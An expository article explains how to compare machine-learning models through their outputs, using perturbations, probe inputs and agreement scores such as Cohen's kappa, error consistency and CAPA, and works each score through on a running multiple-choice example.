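# Comparing AI models by their outputs under perturbations and probe inputs

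## What it means to compare models by their outputs

Researchers can compare two machine-learning models by their outputs to find out how alike they are without looking inside either one. They send both models the same inputs, alter those inputs in controlled ways, and measure how closely the answers agree and whether they change together. Since this requires only inputs and outputs, it works on models with very different designs and on commercial models that outsiders can reach only through an interface. People usually use this method because two models can earn the same accuracy score in different ways, and one of those ways may stop working when conditions change.

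Suppose three image classifiers, A, B and C, tell cows from camels, and each is 95% accurate on the same test set of 1,000 ordinary photographs. In 950 of the photographs, cows stand on grass and camels on sand. In the other 50, the backgrounds are swapped. A and B rely on the background, labeling green as "cow" and sand as "camel", so nearly all of their errors fall on the 50 photographs with swapped backgrounds. C relies on the animal. It also makes 50 errors, but on photographs where the animal is far away, half hidden or badly lit, regardless of the background.

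The example of cows and camels comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), which describes a network that fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches because it could minimise its training error by sorting landscapes by colour. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) turns the example into a numerical toy problem in which the background matches the animal 95 to 99% of the time. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) discusses real networks that fail in the same way, misclassifying cows away from grass. It also discusses a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. The detector had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to combine that with how common pneumonia was there.

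Test accuracy can't separate A, B and C, because all three score 95% and would do so again on a bigger test set of the same kind. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this problem with a network trained to tell stars from moons. The task can be solved by shape, by counting white pixels (moons are smaller), or by location, because the training images always put stars in one pair of corners and moons in the other. As long as the test images follow the same pattern, nobody can tell which rule a model has learned. Fifty of the cow photographs do break the pattern, so someone who checked *which* photographs each model got wrong would become suspicious of A and B. Accuracy leaves out that information and, as *Rashomon Alignment* (2026) notes, does not reveal whether two models err in the same regions.

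Changing the background does separate C from A and B. Pasting each cow onto sand and each camel onto grass makes A and B switch their answers together, while C's answers mostly stay the same.

### The vocabulary

Here, a *model* is anything that maps an input to an output. The *output* may be a label ("cow") or a probability for each class (0.8 cow, 0.2 camel), in which case the label is the class with the highest probability. The probabilities carry more information, but some interfaces return only the label.

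The *input distribution* describes which kinds of inputs occur and how often. Ordinary photographs of cows and camels form one distribution, and the same photographs with their backgrounds swapped form another. A rate of agreement between models applies only to the distribution on which it was measured.

A *cue* is a feature of the input that a model can use to choose its output, such as grass or a hump. A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not part of the task, so a model that relies on it fails when the association no longer holds. All three classifiers could use grass as a shortcut, but only A and B do. Whether a cue is a shortcut depends on the intended task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds. The water behind a bird is irrelevant if the task is to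 recognise the bird, but if the task is to classify birds by habitat, the model should use the water, and the bird's own features are the distraction. The same survey separates associations that exist in the world (waterbirds spend more time near water) from those introduced by data collection, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures. Other papers use the term "Clever Hans behaviour", after a horse that seemed to understand language but was reacting to its questioners' faces.

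A *perturbation* is a controlled change to an input. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) distinguishes perturbations that preserve the correct label from those that change it, and both are useful here. A model's answer should stay the same when a cow is moved from grass to sand, but change when a camel replaces the cow on the grass. *Invariance* is the property that a model's output stays the same under a given change. Whether it is desirable depends on the change. C is largely invariant to the background, as it should be, but A and B are largely invariant to the animal, which is a flaw. (Arjovsky and colleagues use the word for a relation between features and labels that holds across different sources of data, which is a related idea.) The *response profile* of a model is the record of how its output changes on each item under each perturbation.

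A *probe input* is an input that a researcher chooses or builds to show how a model decides. For A and B, an empty meadow could serve as one. Geirhos and colleagues mention a network that could label a lush hillside with no animals on it as a herd of grazing sheep, which suggests that it relied on the landscape to recognise sheep.

*Black-box access* means being able to send a model inputs and read its outputs without seeing its weights (the numbers learned during training) or its activations (the values its internal units take on a given input).

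### Two meanings of "probe"

The word "probe" causes confusion because much of the literature uses it for a method that black-box access rules out. A *linear probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations to see what information a given layer carries. The term comes from Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which found that classes become steadily easier for such a classifier to separate in deeper layers. A probe input is given to the model like any other input, so using one doesn't require access to the activations.

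*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) conflates comparing outputs with methods that need access to a model's internals. It presents OSCAR, a method for locating shortcuts in images, and its review of earlier work describes functional approaches as those that "compare outputs under input perturbations or probes". That is a fair description of the family of methods, but neither of the two works cited for it fits. One is Alain and Bengio's, which needs internal access. The other, *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016), generates images that strongly excite a chosen neuron, using an image-generating network to keep them recognisable. This also needs internal access, because the researcher has to know how active the neuron is and how to change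 the image to increase that activity.

Work on preferred inputs is relevant to comparing models by their outputs because anyone can take an image synthesised to excite a "cow" neuron in one network and send it to a second network through a public interface. Building a probe input may therefore require access to one model's internals even when using it doesn't. A linear probe, however, has to read activations every time it is used.

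### What outputs imply about internals, and the reverse

For two models given the same inputs, *functional similarity* is the similarity of their outputs, and *representational similarity* is the similarity of their internal activations. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) makes this distinction, and most of the field follows it. However, *Measuring Neural Network Similarity* (2026) also counts similar internal representations as functional similarity. Some functional measures need more than black-box access to the models. *Model Correlation Detection via Random Selection Probing* (2025) points out that many existing similarity measures need the model's weights, and the functional measures it lists include some that use gradients and some that stitch pieces of two networks together.

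Representational and functional similarity don't constrain each other equally. Suppose model A labels a photograph "cow" and model C labels it "camel". If the two networks had identical activations up to the last hidden layer and identical final layers, their outputs would be identical too, so the networks must differ in at least one of these. Klabunde and colleagues write that functional dissimilarity implies dissimilar representations at some layer, provided that differences in the final classification layer can't fully account for the different outputs.

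Two models can give different outputs even when their hidden activations are identical. Suppose we copy C, a classifier that labels photographs "cow" or "camel", and swap the two outputs of the copy's final layer. The copy now answers "camel" whenever C answers "cow", and vice versa, so they disagree on every photograph although their hidden activations match exactly. Two nearly identical activations can also yield different labels if they fall on opposite sides of a decision boundary. A handful of disagreements is therefore weak evidence of a large internal difference.

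In the other direction the inference fails outright: similar outputs do not imply similar representations. A familiar case from computing, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, use, is sorting. Quicksort and Mergesort return the same sorted list for any input and get there by different procedures. Neural networks have the same freedom, and in a simple case one can write it down. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study networks with two layers and no nonlinearity, where the hidden activations are $h = W_1 x$ and the output is $\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$. Take any invertible matrix $Q$, replace $W_1$ with $Q W_1$, and replace $W_2$ with $W_2 Q^{-1}$. The output is now

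$$W_2 Q^{-1} Q W_1 x = W_2 W_1 x,$$

exactly as before and for every possible input, while the hidden activations have become $Qh$.

A network's hidden representation can change by more than the rotation or stretching that turns $h$ into $Qh$ while the network still fits its training data. Braun and colleagues show that a network can fit its training data perfectly with almost any pattern of similarities among its hidden activations, including patterns unrelated to the task. They then took an ordinary nonlinear network that classified handwritten digits and reshaped its hidden activations for 1,024 training images until a plot of them looked like a picture of two elephants. The predicted labels stayed the same across the entire training set.

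Braun and colleagues built the elephant network on purpose, and they also prove that in linear networks, the solutions most robust to noise in their weights must have representations that reflect the task. So two networks from ordinary training may well be more alike inside than the mathematics requires. How much more is an empirical question, and *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason for caution. Nielsen and colleagues study a broad class of models that includes standard classifiers and language models. If two models in this class assign exactly the same probabilities on every input, and their internal vectors span the available space, their final representations must match up to an invertible linear transformation. This guarantee does not extend to models whose probabilities are only nearly equal.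 Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs whose output probabilities are arbitrarily close, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ), but whose representations are not related by any linear transformation. They also trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and found some pairs with similarly good performance but substantially different representations.

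*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) derives the claim that representational similarity does guarantee functional similarity, but it uses different definitions, based on the information that two models preserve. It defines representational similarity as the special case of functional similarity in which the task is to reconstruct the input, so similarity on that task carries over to any task that depends on the input. Two models that are similar in this sense can still give different answers, as C and the copy of C with its outputs swapped do.

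An agreement score also describes only the inputs tested. Klabunde and colleagues warn that a high score may only mean that the inputs were easy, and that unfamiliar inputs tend to amplify differences. A and C agree on about 900 of the 950 photographs with the expected background, but this is because of the photographs, since the two models rely on entirely different cues. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) gives much stronger evidence of similarity. In that study, 50 networks with widely different weights, trained on a problem in number theory, agreed on 99.2% of test predictions on average, and no pair fell below 98.8%. The paper concludes that all 50 effectively compute the same function. This seems right for inputs like those in the test set, and a further check found that the networks' solutions had broadly the same structure. The agreement figure alone cannot support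 a claim about other kinds of input.

### Origins, and the order of work

The idea of scoring agreement item by item is older than neural networks. Researchers in psychology, medicine and the social sciences needed to know whether two people rating the same cases agreed more often than they would by chance, and Cohen's kappa, which measures this, is still in use. People who combine several models into a voting group, or ensemble, wanted measures of diversity because a vote corrects errors only if the members make different ones. In vision science, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann trace the idea to David Green, who argued that a theory of perception should predict a person's response to each stimulus and not just the average score, and who foresaw that accuracy would stop being a good measure once models improved. Geirhos and colleagues adapted kappa to compare the errors that people and image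 classifiers make on the same pictures.

A comparison today usually runs in this order, with the cheap steps before the expensive ones:

1. Choose the inputs and state what distribution they come from. Both models must get exactly the same items, and the items should be hard enough that neither model gets everything right.
2. Score how far the outputs agree, item by item.
3. Check whether chance, high accuracy or a batch of hard items would have produced that much agreement anyway.
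4. Perturb the cue under suspicion and compare the two response profiles.
5. If there is no obvious suspect, or if the models still look the same, search for or generate probe inputs on which their answers come apart.
6. Compare both models with a *reference model*, one that somebody has trained so that the cue it relies on is known.
7. Where the weights are available, look inside.

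## Scoring how far two models agree

Suppose two language models answer the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. Model 1 gets 100 questions wrong and model 2 gets 200 wrong. On 60 questions both are wrong, and on 45 of those 60 they pick the same wrong option. These invented numbers split the questions like this:

| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 760 |
| Only model 1 wrong | 40 |
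| Only model 2 wrong | 140 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 45 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 15 |

Three common formulas give this pair similarity scores of 0.29, 0.31 and 0.74. On all three scales, 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The formulas differ in which rows of the table count as agreement and in what "chance" means.

### Counting disagreements

The crudest measure is the difference in accuracy, $|a_1 - a_2|$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the shares of questions each model gets right. It runs from 0 to 1, and computing it requires knowing the correct answers. For models with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, it is $|0.9 - 0.8| = 0.1$, whether or not they get the same questions wrong.

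*Disagreement* is the share of inputs on which two models give different answers:

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \neq \hat{y}'_i]$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ and $\hat{y}'_i$ are the two models' answers to item $i$, and the bracket is 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. Our pair differs on 40 + 140 + 15 = 195 questions, so $d = 0.195$. Disagreement, which some papers call "churn" or "jitter", also runs from 0 to 1. It doesn't depend on the correct answers, so you can compute it on unlabeled inputs. Its weakness is that accuracy limits how large it can get, because two models have to agree wherever both are right. Two models that are each 95% accurate can differ on at most 10% of inputs, however differently they work.

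One remedy is to divide the disagreement by an error rate. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) tested whether image classifiers trained from different random starting weights differ more than variants sampled around a single trained network. The variants had different accuracies, and a less accurate network has more room to disagree, so the paper used *error-corrected disagreement*, $d/(1-a)$, where $a$ is the sampled network's accuracy. It found that independent training runs gave a better combination of accuracy and diversity. For our pair, the score is 0.975 (0.195/0.2) if we divide by model 2's error rate and 1.95 if we divide by model 1's. The score therefore depends on which model's error rate we use, and it has no fixed upper limit.

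To make such scores readable, Fort and colleagues worked out how much two models would disagree if their errors were unrelated. With $C$ answer options, the figure is

$$d_{\text{ind}} = a_1(1-a_2) + (1-a_1)a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)\frac{C-2}{C-1}.$$

The first two terms cover questions that only one model gets right, and the last covers questions that both get wrong with different answers. For our pair, $d_{\text{ind}}$ is 0.273, well above the observed 0.195. Fort and colleagues treat $d_{\text{ind}}$ as an upper limit, which holds only if the models' errors are independent or overlap more than independent errors would. If our two models had never both missed the same question, they would have disagreed on 300 questions.

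*Min-max-normalised disagreement* uses the true limits. With error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, disagreement can't fall below $|e_1 - e_2|$ or rise above $e_1 + e_2$ (or 1, if the sum is larger). The measure gives the position of the observed value between the two:

$$d_{\text{norm}} = \frac{d - |e_1 - e_2|}{\min(e_1 + e_2,\, 1) - |e_1 - e_2|}$$

For our pair this is (0.195 − 0.1)/(0.3 − 0.1) = 0.475. Klabunde and Lemmerich (2022) introduced the measure in *On the Prediction Instability of Graph Neural Networks*, a study of networks that classify the nodes of a graph. They trained each kind of network 50 times from different starting weights. On one dataset the networks were about 76% accurate and disagreed on 3.75% of nodes, and on another they were about 91% accurate and disagreed on 3.64%. The normalised values were much further apart, at 6.4% and 17.5%, because the more accurate networks had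 far less room to disagree.

A score of 0, which Klabunde and colleagues describe as perfect agreement, means that only if the two models are equally accurate. If model 2 had repeated all of model 1's wrong answers and added 100 errors of its own, the score would be 0 but the models would still disagree on 100 questions. On four-option questions, models with independent errors would score 0.87 if they had the accuracies of our pair, 0.97 if both were 95% accurate, and 0.67 if both were 50% accurate, so a score of 1 does not mean that two models are unrelated. The score is undefined when one model makes no errors, because the two limits are then equal.

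### Correcting for chance

Chance-corrected measures share one formula:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The numerator is the observed agreement $p_o$ minus the agreement $p_e$ expected if the models were independent. The denominator, $1 - p_e$, is the largest value this difference can take. A score of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative score means less agreement than chance.

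*Cohen's kappa* estimates chance agreement from how often each model gives each answer. If the first model gives answer $c$ on $k_c$ of the $N$ items and the second gives it on $k'_c$, then chance agreement is $p_e = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_c k_c k'_c$. This calculation doesn't require knowing the correct answers. If both models in our example choose the letters A to D equally often, $p_e$ is 0.25 and kappa is (0.805 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.74.

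That is a high score for two models that share fewer than a third of model 2's errors. It is high because 760 of the 805 agreements are correct answers, and any two models this accurate would share most of those. *What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025) gives the example of two raters who both get the same five of six items right and give different wrong answers to the sixth. Their kappa is 0.71, even though they disagree on the only item where they could have shared a mistake.

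*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) adds an objection specific to multiple-choice tests. The label "cow" means the same thing on every photograph, but option B on one question is unrelated to option B on the next. Reordering the options would change the letter counts without changing what the models know.

Kappa can also come out too low. In *CAPRA* (2026), two reviewers judged ten reports against one criterion. One reviewer passed all ten and the other passed nine. They agreed 90% of the time, but because nearly every verdict was a pass, the agreement expected by chance was also 90%, so kappa was 0. *CAPRA* recommends reporting the raw agreement next to kappa, which at least lets readers see when this has happened.

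Researchers disagree about how chance agreement should depend on the two raters. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time and another 20%, and we score each answer only as right or wrong. Chance agreement is then 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, so an observed agreement of 0.5 gives a kappa of 0.26. Two models that are each right half the time have a chance agreement of 0.5, so the same observed agreement gives a kappa of 0. Scott's pi pools the two raters' answers before estimating chance, and gives 0 in both cases. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) prefers Scott's pi for checking automatic graders against people, because kappa rewards a grader for passing a different share of answers than the human does. Goel and colleagues prefer kappa's treatment for comparing models, because agreement half the time is more surprising when the accuracies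 are far apart. Both choices seem right for their purposes, since being too lenient makes a grader worse, while a difference in accuracy between two models should be adjusted for before asking whether they make the same mistakes.

### Error consistency

*Error consistency* applies Cohen's kappa to a simpler record, in which each answer is only "right" or "wrong". The observed agreement is the share of items that both models get right or both get wrong, and chance agreement follows from the accuracies:

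$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

For our pair, the observed agreement is (760 + 60)/1000 = 0.82 and the agreement expected by chance is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. Error consistency is therefore 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31. This is lower than the Cohen's kappa of 0.74 almost entirely because the baseline is different. Two independent models with these accuracies would both be right on 720 questions, so the observed 760 is only slightly more than chance. Our models are also both wrong on 60 questions, compared with about 20 for independent models.

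The score can range from −1 to 1, though the models' accuracies set tighter limits. Computing it requires the correct answers and each model's answers, or just a record of which answers were right. It doesn't require the models' probabilities. Its main weakness, shown in the last row of the table, is that it doesn't distinguish between different wrong answers and identical ones. The 15 questions on which the models give different wrong answers count as agreement, just like the 45 on which they give the same wrong answer. Two models that erred on every question and never gave the same answer would have an observed agreement of 1. Error consistency also becomes uninformative when nearly every answer is right, because there are hardly any errors to compare.

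Geirhos and colleagues introduced the measure in 2020 to compare the mistakes of people and image-recognition networks. They used data from an earlier experiment in which ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then chose among 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. The pictures included line drawings, silhouettes, and "cue conflict" images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Sixteen standard networks classified the same pictures.

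In the three experiments with altered pictures, average consistency was higher between networks than between people. The highest score for any pair, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which belong to different families and have 121 and 18 layers. Consistency between networks and people was close to zero on line drawings and cue conflict images, and networks that were better at ordinary photographs were no closer to people on either. On silhouettes, however, more accurate networks made somewhat more human-like errors.

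Geirhos and colleagues also tested CORnet-S, a network with recurrent connections that other researchers had designed to resemble the primate visual system and had called the best current model of that system. On cue conflict images, its average consistency with people was 0.066. ResNet-50, an ordinary network, scored 0.068, and AlexNet, from 2012, scored 0.080. People scored 0.331 with one another. Despite its design, CORnet-S made mistakes much like ResNet-50's, and the two networks scored 0.711 with each other.

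Geirhos and colleagues concluded from these results that the networks used fairly similar strategies and that people used a different one. The conclusion about people is safer, because different strategies can still produce the same errors. Two networks could also fail on the same picture but assign it to different wrong categories, since there were 16 to choose from.

### Comparing probabilities

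All the measures so far use only each model's final answer, so they are unstable when two options are nearly tied. In an example from Goel and colleagues, two models assign probabilities of (0.49, 0.51) and (0.51, 0.49) to two options, so their answers differ even though the models are almost identical. Two models at (0.99, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.49) give the same answer, although the first is nearly certain and the second is close to guessing.

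The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* compares the probabilities directly. For each item it takes the average of the two models' distributions, measures how far each model is from that average using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and then averages the results:

$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\text{KL}(P_i \,\|\, M_i) + \text{KL}(P'_i \,\|\, M_i)\Big], \qquad M_i = \frac{P_i + P'_i}{2}$$

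With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The nearly tied pair scores 0.0003 and the pair with different confidence scores 0.27, which is the order we would want. We can compute the divergence without knowing the correct answers. If the models report only their answers and we treat each answer as having probability 1, the divergence equals the plain disagreement rate, which is 0.195 for our pair.

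Like disagreement, divergence can't show whether two accurate models make the same mistakes. Both models put most of their probability on the correct options, so the divergence between them is small either way. Goel and colleagues considered correcting divergence for accuracy but left that as an open problem.

### Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement

Goel and colleagues studied language models that grade or train other language models, where shared mistakes are especially troublesome because the grader may not notice them. They wanted a score that adjusts for accuracy, treats different wrong answers as disagreement, and uses probabilities when they are available. Their measure, *CAPA*, keeps the formula for kappa but changes how both observed agreement and chance agreement are calculated.

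Begin with the observed agreement. Suppose that on question $x$ each model picks its answer at random, following its own probabilities. The chance that both pick option $o$ is $p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$. Adding this up over the options gives the chance that they agree on the question, and averaging over the set of questions $D$ gives

$$c^p_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{o \in O(x)} p_1(o)\,p_2(o),$$

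where $O(x)$ is the set of options for question $x$.

The chance agreement requires a picture of two models that have the right accuracies but nothing else in common. Let $\bar{p}_1$ and $\bar{p}_2$ be the average probability each model puts on the correct option. CAPA's imaginary independent models put exactly that much on the correct option of every question, and spread the rest evenly over the wrong ones. With $n$ options, each wrong option gets $(1-\bar{p}_1)/(n-1)$ from the first model and $(1-\bar{p}_2)/(n-1)$ from the second. The chance that both pick a particular wrong option is the product of these, and since there are $n-1$ wrong options, the chance that they agree on some wrong answer is

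$$(n-1)\cdot\frac{1-\bar{p}_1}{n-1}\cdot\frac{1-\bar{p}_2}{n-1} = \frac{(1-\bar{p}_1)(1-\bar{p}_2)}{n-1}.$$

Adding the chance that both are right, and allowing the number of options to vary, gives

$$c^p_{\text{exp}} = \bar{p}_1\bar{p}_2 + (1-\bar{p}_1)(1-\bar{p}_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{1}{|O(x)|-1}, \qquad \kappa_p = \frac{c^p_{\text{obs}} - c^p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c^p_{\text{exp}}}.$$

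CAPA lies between −1 and 1. When a model returns only an answer, Goel and colleagues give that answer a probability of 1. For our pair, the observed agreement is then 0.805, the chance agreement is 0.72 + 0.02/3 = 0.727, and CAPA is 0.078/0.273, or about 0.29. The denominator, 0.273, is also the disagreement that Fort and colleagues' formula gave for independent models, so when models return only answers, CAPA is one minus the ratio of their actual disagreement to the disagreement expected if they were independent.

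CAPA and error consistency are close here, at 0.29 and 0.31, partly by chance. Error consistency stays at 0.31 whichever wrong answers the models give on the 60 questions they both get wrong. CAPA would be 0.34 if they gave the same wrong answer on all 60, 0.20 if they did so on 20 (the expected number if each picked uniformly at random among three wrong options), and 0.12 if they never did. When questions have only two options, there is only one possible wrong answer, so CAPA with hard answers reduces to error consistency.

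Using probabilities instead of only the chosen answers can change the score a great deal. Goel and colleagues give an example with two models and two questions, each with options A and B. The first model gives A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the second gives it 0.7 and 0.6. The correct answers are A on the first question and B on the second. Both models choose A each time, so both get the first question right and the second wrong, and their error consistency is the maximum of 1. CAPA, which uses the probabilities, has an observed agreement of 0.61 and a chance agreement of 0.505, which gives a score of 0.21. The scores differ mostly because neither model is very sure of its answers.

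CAPA can therefore give two identical models a score of 0. Suppose a model puts 0.7 on the correct option of every four-option question and 0.1 on each of the others, and is compared with an exact copy. The observed agreement is 0.49 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.52. The chance agreement is also 0.52, because the model's probabilities match those of the hypothetical independent model that CAPA uses as its baseline, so the score is 0. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models is also 0, but on that scale 0 means identical. The divergence is therefore the right measure of whether two sets of probabilities match. CAPA measures whether the models put probability on the same answers more than their accuracies would predict.

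For questions with free-form answers, Goel and colleagues assume that independent models would almost never give the same wrong answer. Chance agreement is then just $a_1 a_2$, which would make CAPA 0.30 for the counts in our example.

### When wrong answers are not equally tempting

CAPA's chance agreement assumes that an independent model spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. Test writers usually try to make this false by including wrong options that people are likely to choose, and language models tend to choose them too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both missed a four-option question on one leaderboard, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if errors were spread evenly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a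 question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Whether a person or a model wrote an option can also matter. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026), a test of reasoning about social situations, includes questions with one wrong option written by a person and two written by a language model. The human-written option drew 22.1% of the errors and the machine-written ones about 39% each, whereas an even split would give each a third.

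How much this distorts CAPA depends on the models' accuracy. Suppose that on every question, 80% of each model's errors go to the same wrong option and 10% go to each of the other two. Two models that err independently will then give the same wrong answer on 66% of the questions they both get wrong. If both are 40% accurate, CAPA is 0.16, even though their only link is that they favor the same wrong options. For models with the accuracies of our pair, 90% and 80%, CAPA is only 0.02, because independent models this accurate are rarely both wrong. The distortion is therefore worst on hard tests, which also provide the most errors to study.

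The assumption also fails if a model favors certain answer letters. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for patterns in the errors of 24 models and found that the largest, beyond overall skill, was a preference among answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the preference stayed with the letter rather than the content. The pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and only a smaller excess remained without it, so this is probably a minor problem when comparing stronger models. Rotating the options is an easy way to check for it.

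Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, replace the even spread with an estimate. They asked 38 models every question five times, which also gives a rough idea of a model's probabilities when the interface returns only answers. Their raw score, in the simple case of one answer per question, is the number of shared wrong answers divided by the number of questions that at least one of the two models gets wrong. For our pair that is 45/240, or 0.19. The expected value is

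$$\frac{e_1 e_2}{e_1 + e_2 - e_1 e_2}\,\bar{h},$$

where the fraction is the chance that both models are wrong given that at least one is, and $\bar{h}$ is how often wrong answers from the *other* models in the study coincide on the same question, averaged over questions. They then apply the usual formula for kappa. If the other models' wrong answers coincide a third of the time, our pair scores 0.17. If they coincide three quarters of the time, as our pair's own do, it scores 0.14.

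Whether to make this correction depends on the goal. Many models may choose the same option because the question is badly written, in which case a shared choice is weak evidence that two models are alike. But if they choose it because every model in the study relies on the same shortcut, Tieman and Markou's baseline will include the effect of that shortcut, and the corrected score will show only how much more alike the pair is than the other models are. The corrected score is therefore useful for finding the most independent pair in a collection, while the uncorrected score is better for finding a weakness that the whole collection shares.

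### More than two models

A low rate of disagreement in every pair doesn't guarantee that a group agrees on most items, because different pairs can disagree on different items. Two measures describe the group directly. *Ambiguity* is the share of items on which at least one pair of models disagrees, and *discrepancy* is the largest disagreement between any two models. For a group of models $\mathcal{M}$,

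$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{m,m' \in \mathcal{M}}\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i^{m} \neq \hat{y}_i^{m'}], \qquad \text{discrepancy} = \max_{m,m' \in \mathcal{M}} d(m,m').$$

Both measures range from 0 to 1 and require only the models' answers. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) introduced them to find out how many people would get a different decision if an institution had picked another model. It compared one baseline model with all the models of the same kind that were nearly as accurate. In data on predicting whether defendants will reoffend, switching to a model only 1% less accurate than the best could change the prediction for over 17% of people, and the choice of model affected 44% of people. The formulas above are Klabunde and colleagues' broader version, which counts disagreements between any two models rather than only those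 with a baseline.

Marx and colleagues also show how much the two measures can differ. They describe four classifiers that sort 100 points into two classes. Each gets 75 points right, and each is wrong on a different 25. Any two of them therefore disagree on 50 points, so the discrepancy is 50%. But on every point, one classifier disagrees with the other three, so the ambiguity is 100%.

Those pairwise figures don't even determine the ambiguity. Four other classifiers could all agree on 25 points and split two against two on the other 75, with a different pairing in each block of 25. Any two of these would also disagree on exactly 50 points, yet the ambiguity would be 75%. The table of pairwise disagreements would be the same for both groups. Goel and colleagues' version of CAPA for several models averages observed and chance agreement over all pairs, so it has the same limitation.

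A drawback of ambiguity is that it can only rise as the group grows, and one erratic model can push it up by disagreeing with all the others. Klabunde and colleagues describe a less sensitive alternative, the *stable core*, which is the share of items on which all the models, or some fixed proportion such as 90%, give the same answer. Ambiguity and discrepancy both also rely on hard answers, which can flip when the underlying scores change slightly. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) found high values of both among 100 sampled classifiers and traced them to class scores that were often nearly tied. It also points out that searching through every possible neural network of a given accuracy is infeasible, so for neural networks these figures describe only the models someone has trained.

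### Choosing a measure

| What is available | Measure that fits |
|---|---|
| Answers only, with the correct answers known | CAPA with hard answers, or error consistency if the record shows only right and wrong |
| Probabilities, with the correct answers known | CAPA |
| No correct answers | Disagreement, or Jensen–Shannon divergence if there are probabilities; Cohen's kappa if the answers are fixed categories |
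| More than two models | Ambiguity and discrepancy, alongside the pairwise scores |

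## Ruling out chance, accuracy and hard items as causes of agreement

Our two language models, which got 100 and 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, have an error consistency of 0.31. This may be because they answer in a similar way, but two models with nothing in common can score that high if some questions are much harder than others or if the answer key contains mistakes. On a very short test, they can also do so by chance. A low score can mislead too, because a difference in accuracy limits how high the score can be.

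### Unequal accuracies

Error consistency can reach 1 only if the two models are equally accurate. With accuracies of 90% and 80%, exactly one model must be right on at least 10% of questions, so observed agreement can't exceed 0.9. Chance agreement is 0.74, so error consistency can't exceed (0.9 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74), or 0.62. Our pair's 0.31 is half that limit. For models that are 95% and 55% accurate, the limit is 0.12, even if the weaker model misses every question the stronger one misses. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) therefore advises against interpreting the score without looking at the accuracies.

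In the extreme case, one model makes no errors. If the other model's accuracy is $a$, the two agree only when the other is right, so observed agreement is $a$. Chance agreement is also $a$, so the score is 0 for any $a$ below 1. This zero is not evidence that the models use different strategies, because they could not have shared any errors. If both models are perfect, the formula divides zero by zero and the score is undefined.

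Klein and colleagues also give the score a more concrete meaning. Imagine that one model copies the other's result (right or wrong) on a random share $p_{\text{copy}}$ of the items and answers the rest independently. If the accuracies are equal, the models agree on all the copied items and on a chance-level share of the others:

$$p_o = p_{\text{copy}} + (1-p_{\text{copy}})\,p_e, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e} = p_{\text{copy}}.$$

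An error consistency of 0.4 between equally accurate models is thus what you would see if one copied 40% of its results from the other. When the accuracies differ, a mismatch factor enters. With $a_1$ for the accuracy of the model being copied and $a_2$ for that of the copier, it is

$$\kappa = p_{\text{copy}}\cdot\frac{2a_1(1-a_1)}{a_1(1-a_2)+a_2(1-a_1)}.$$

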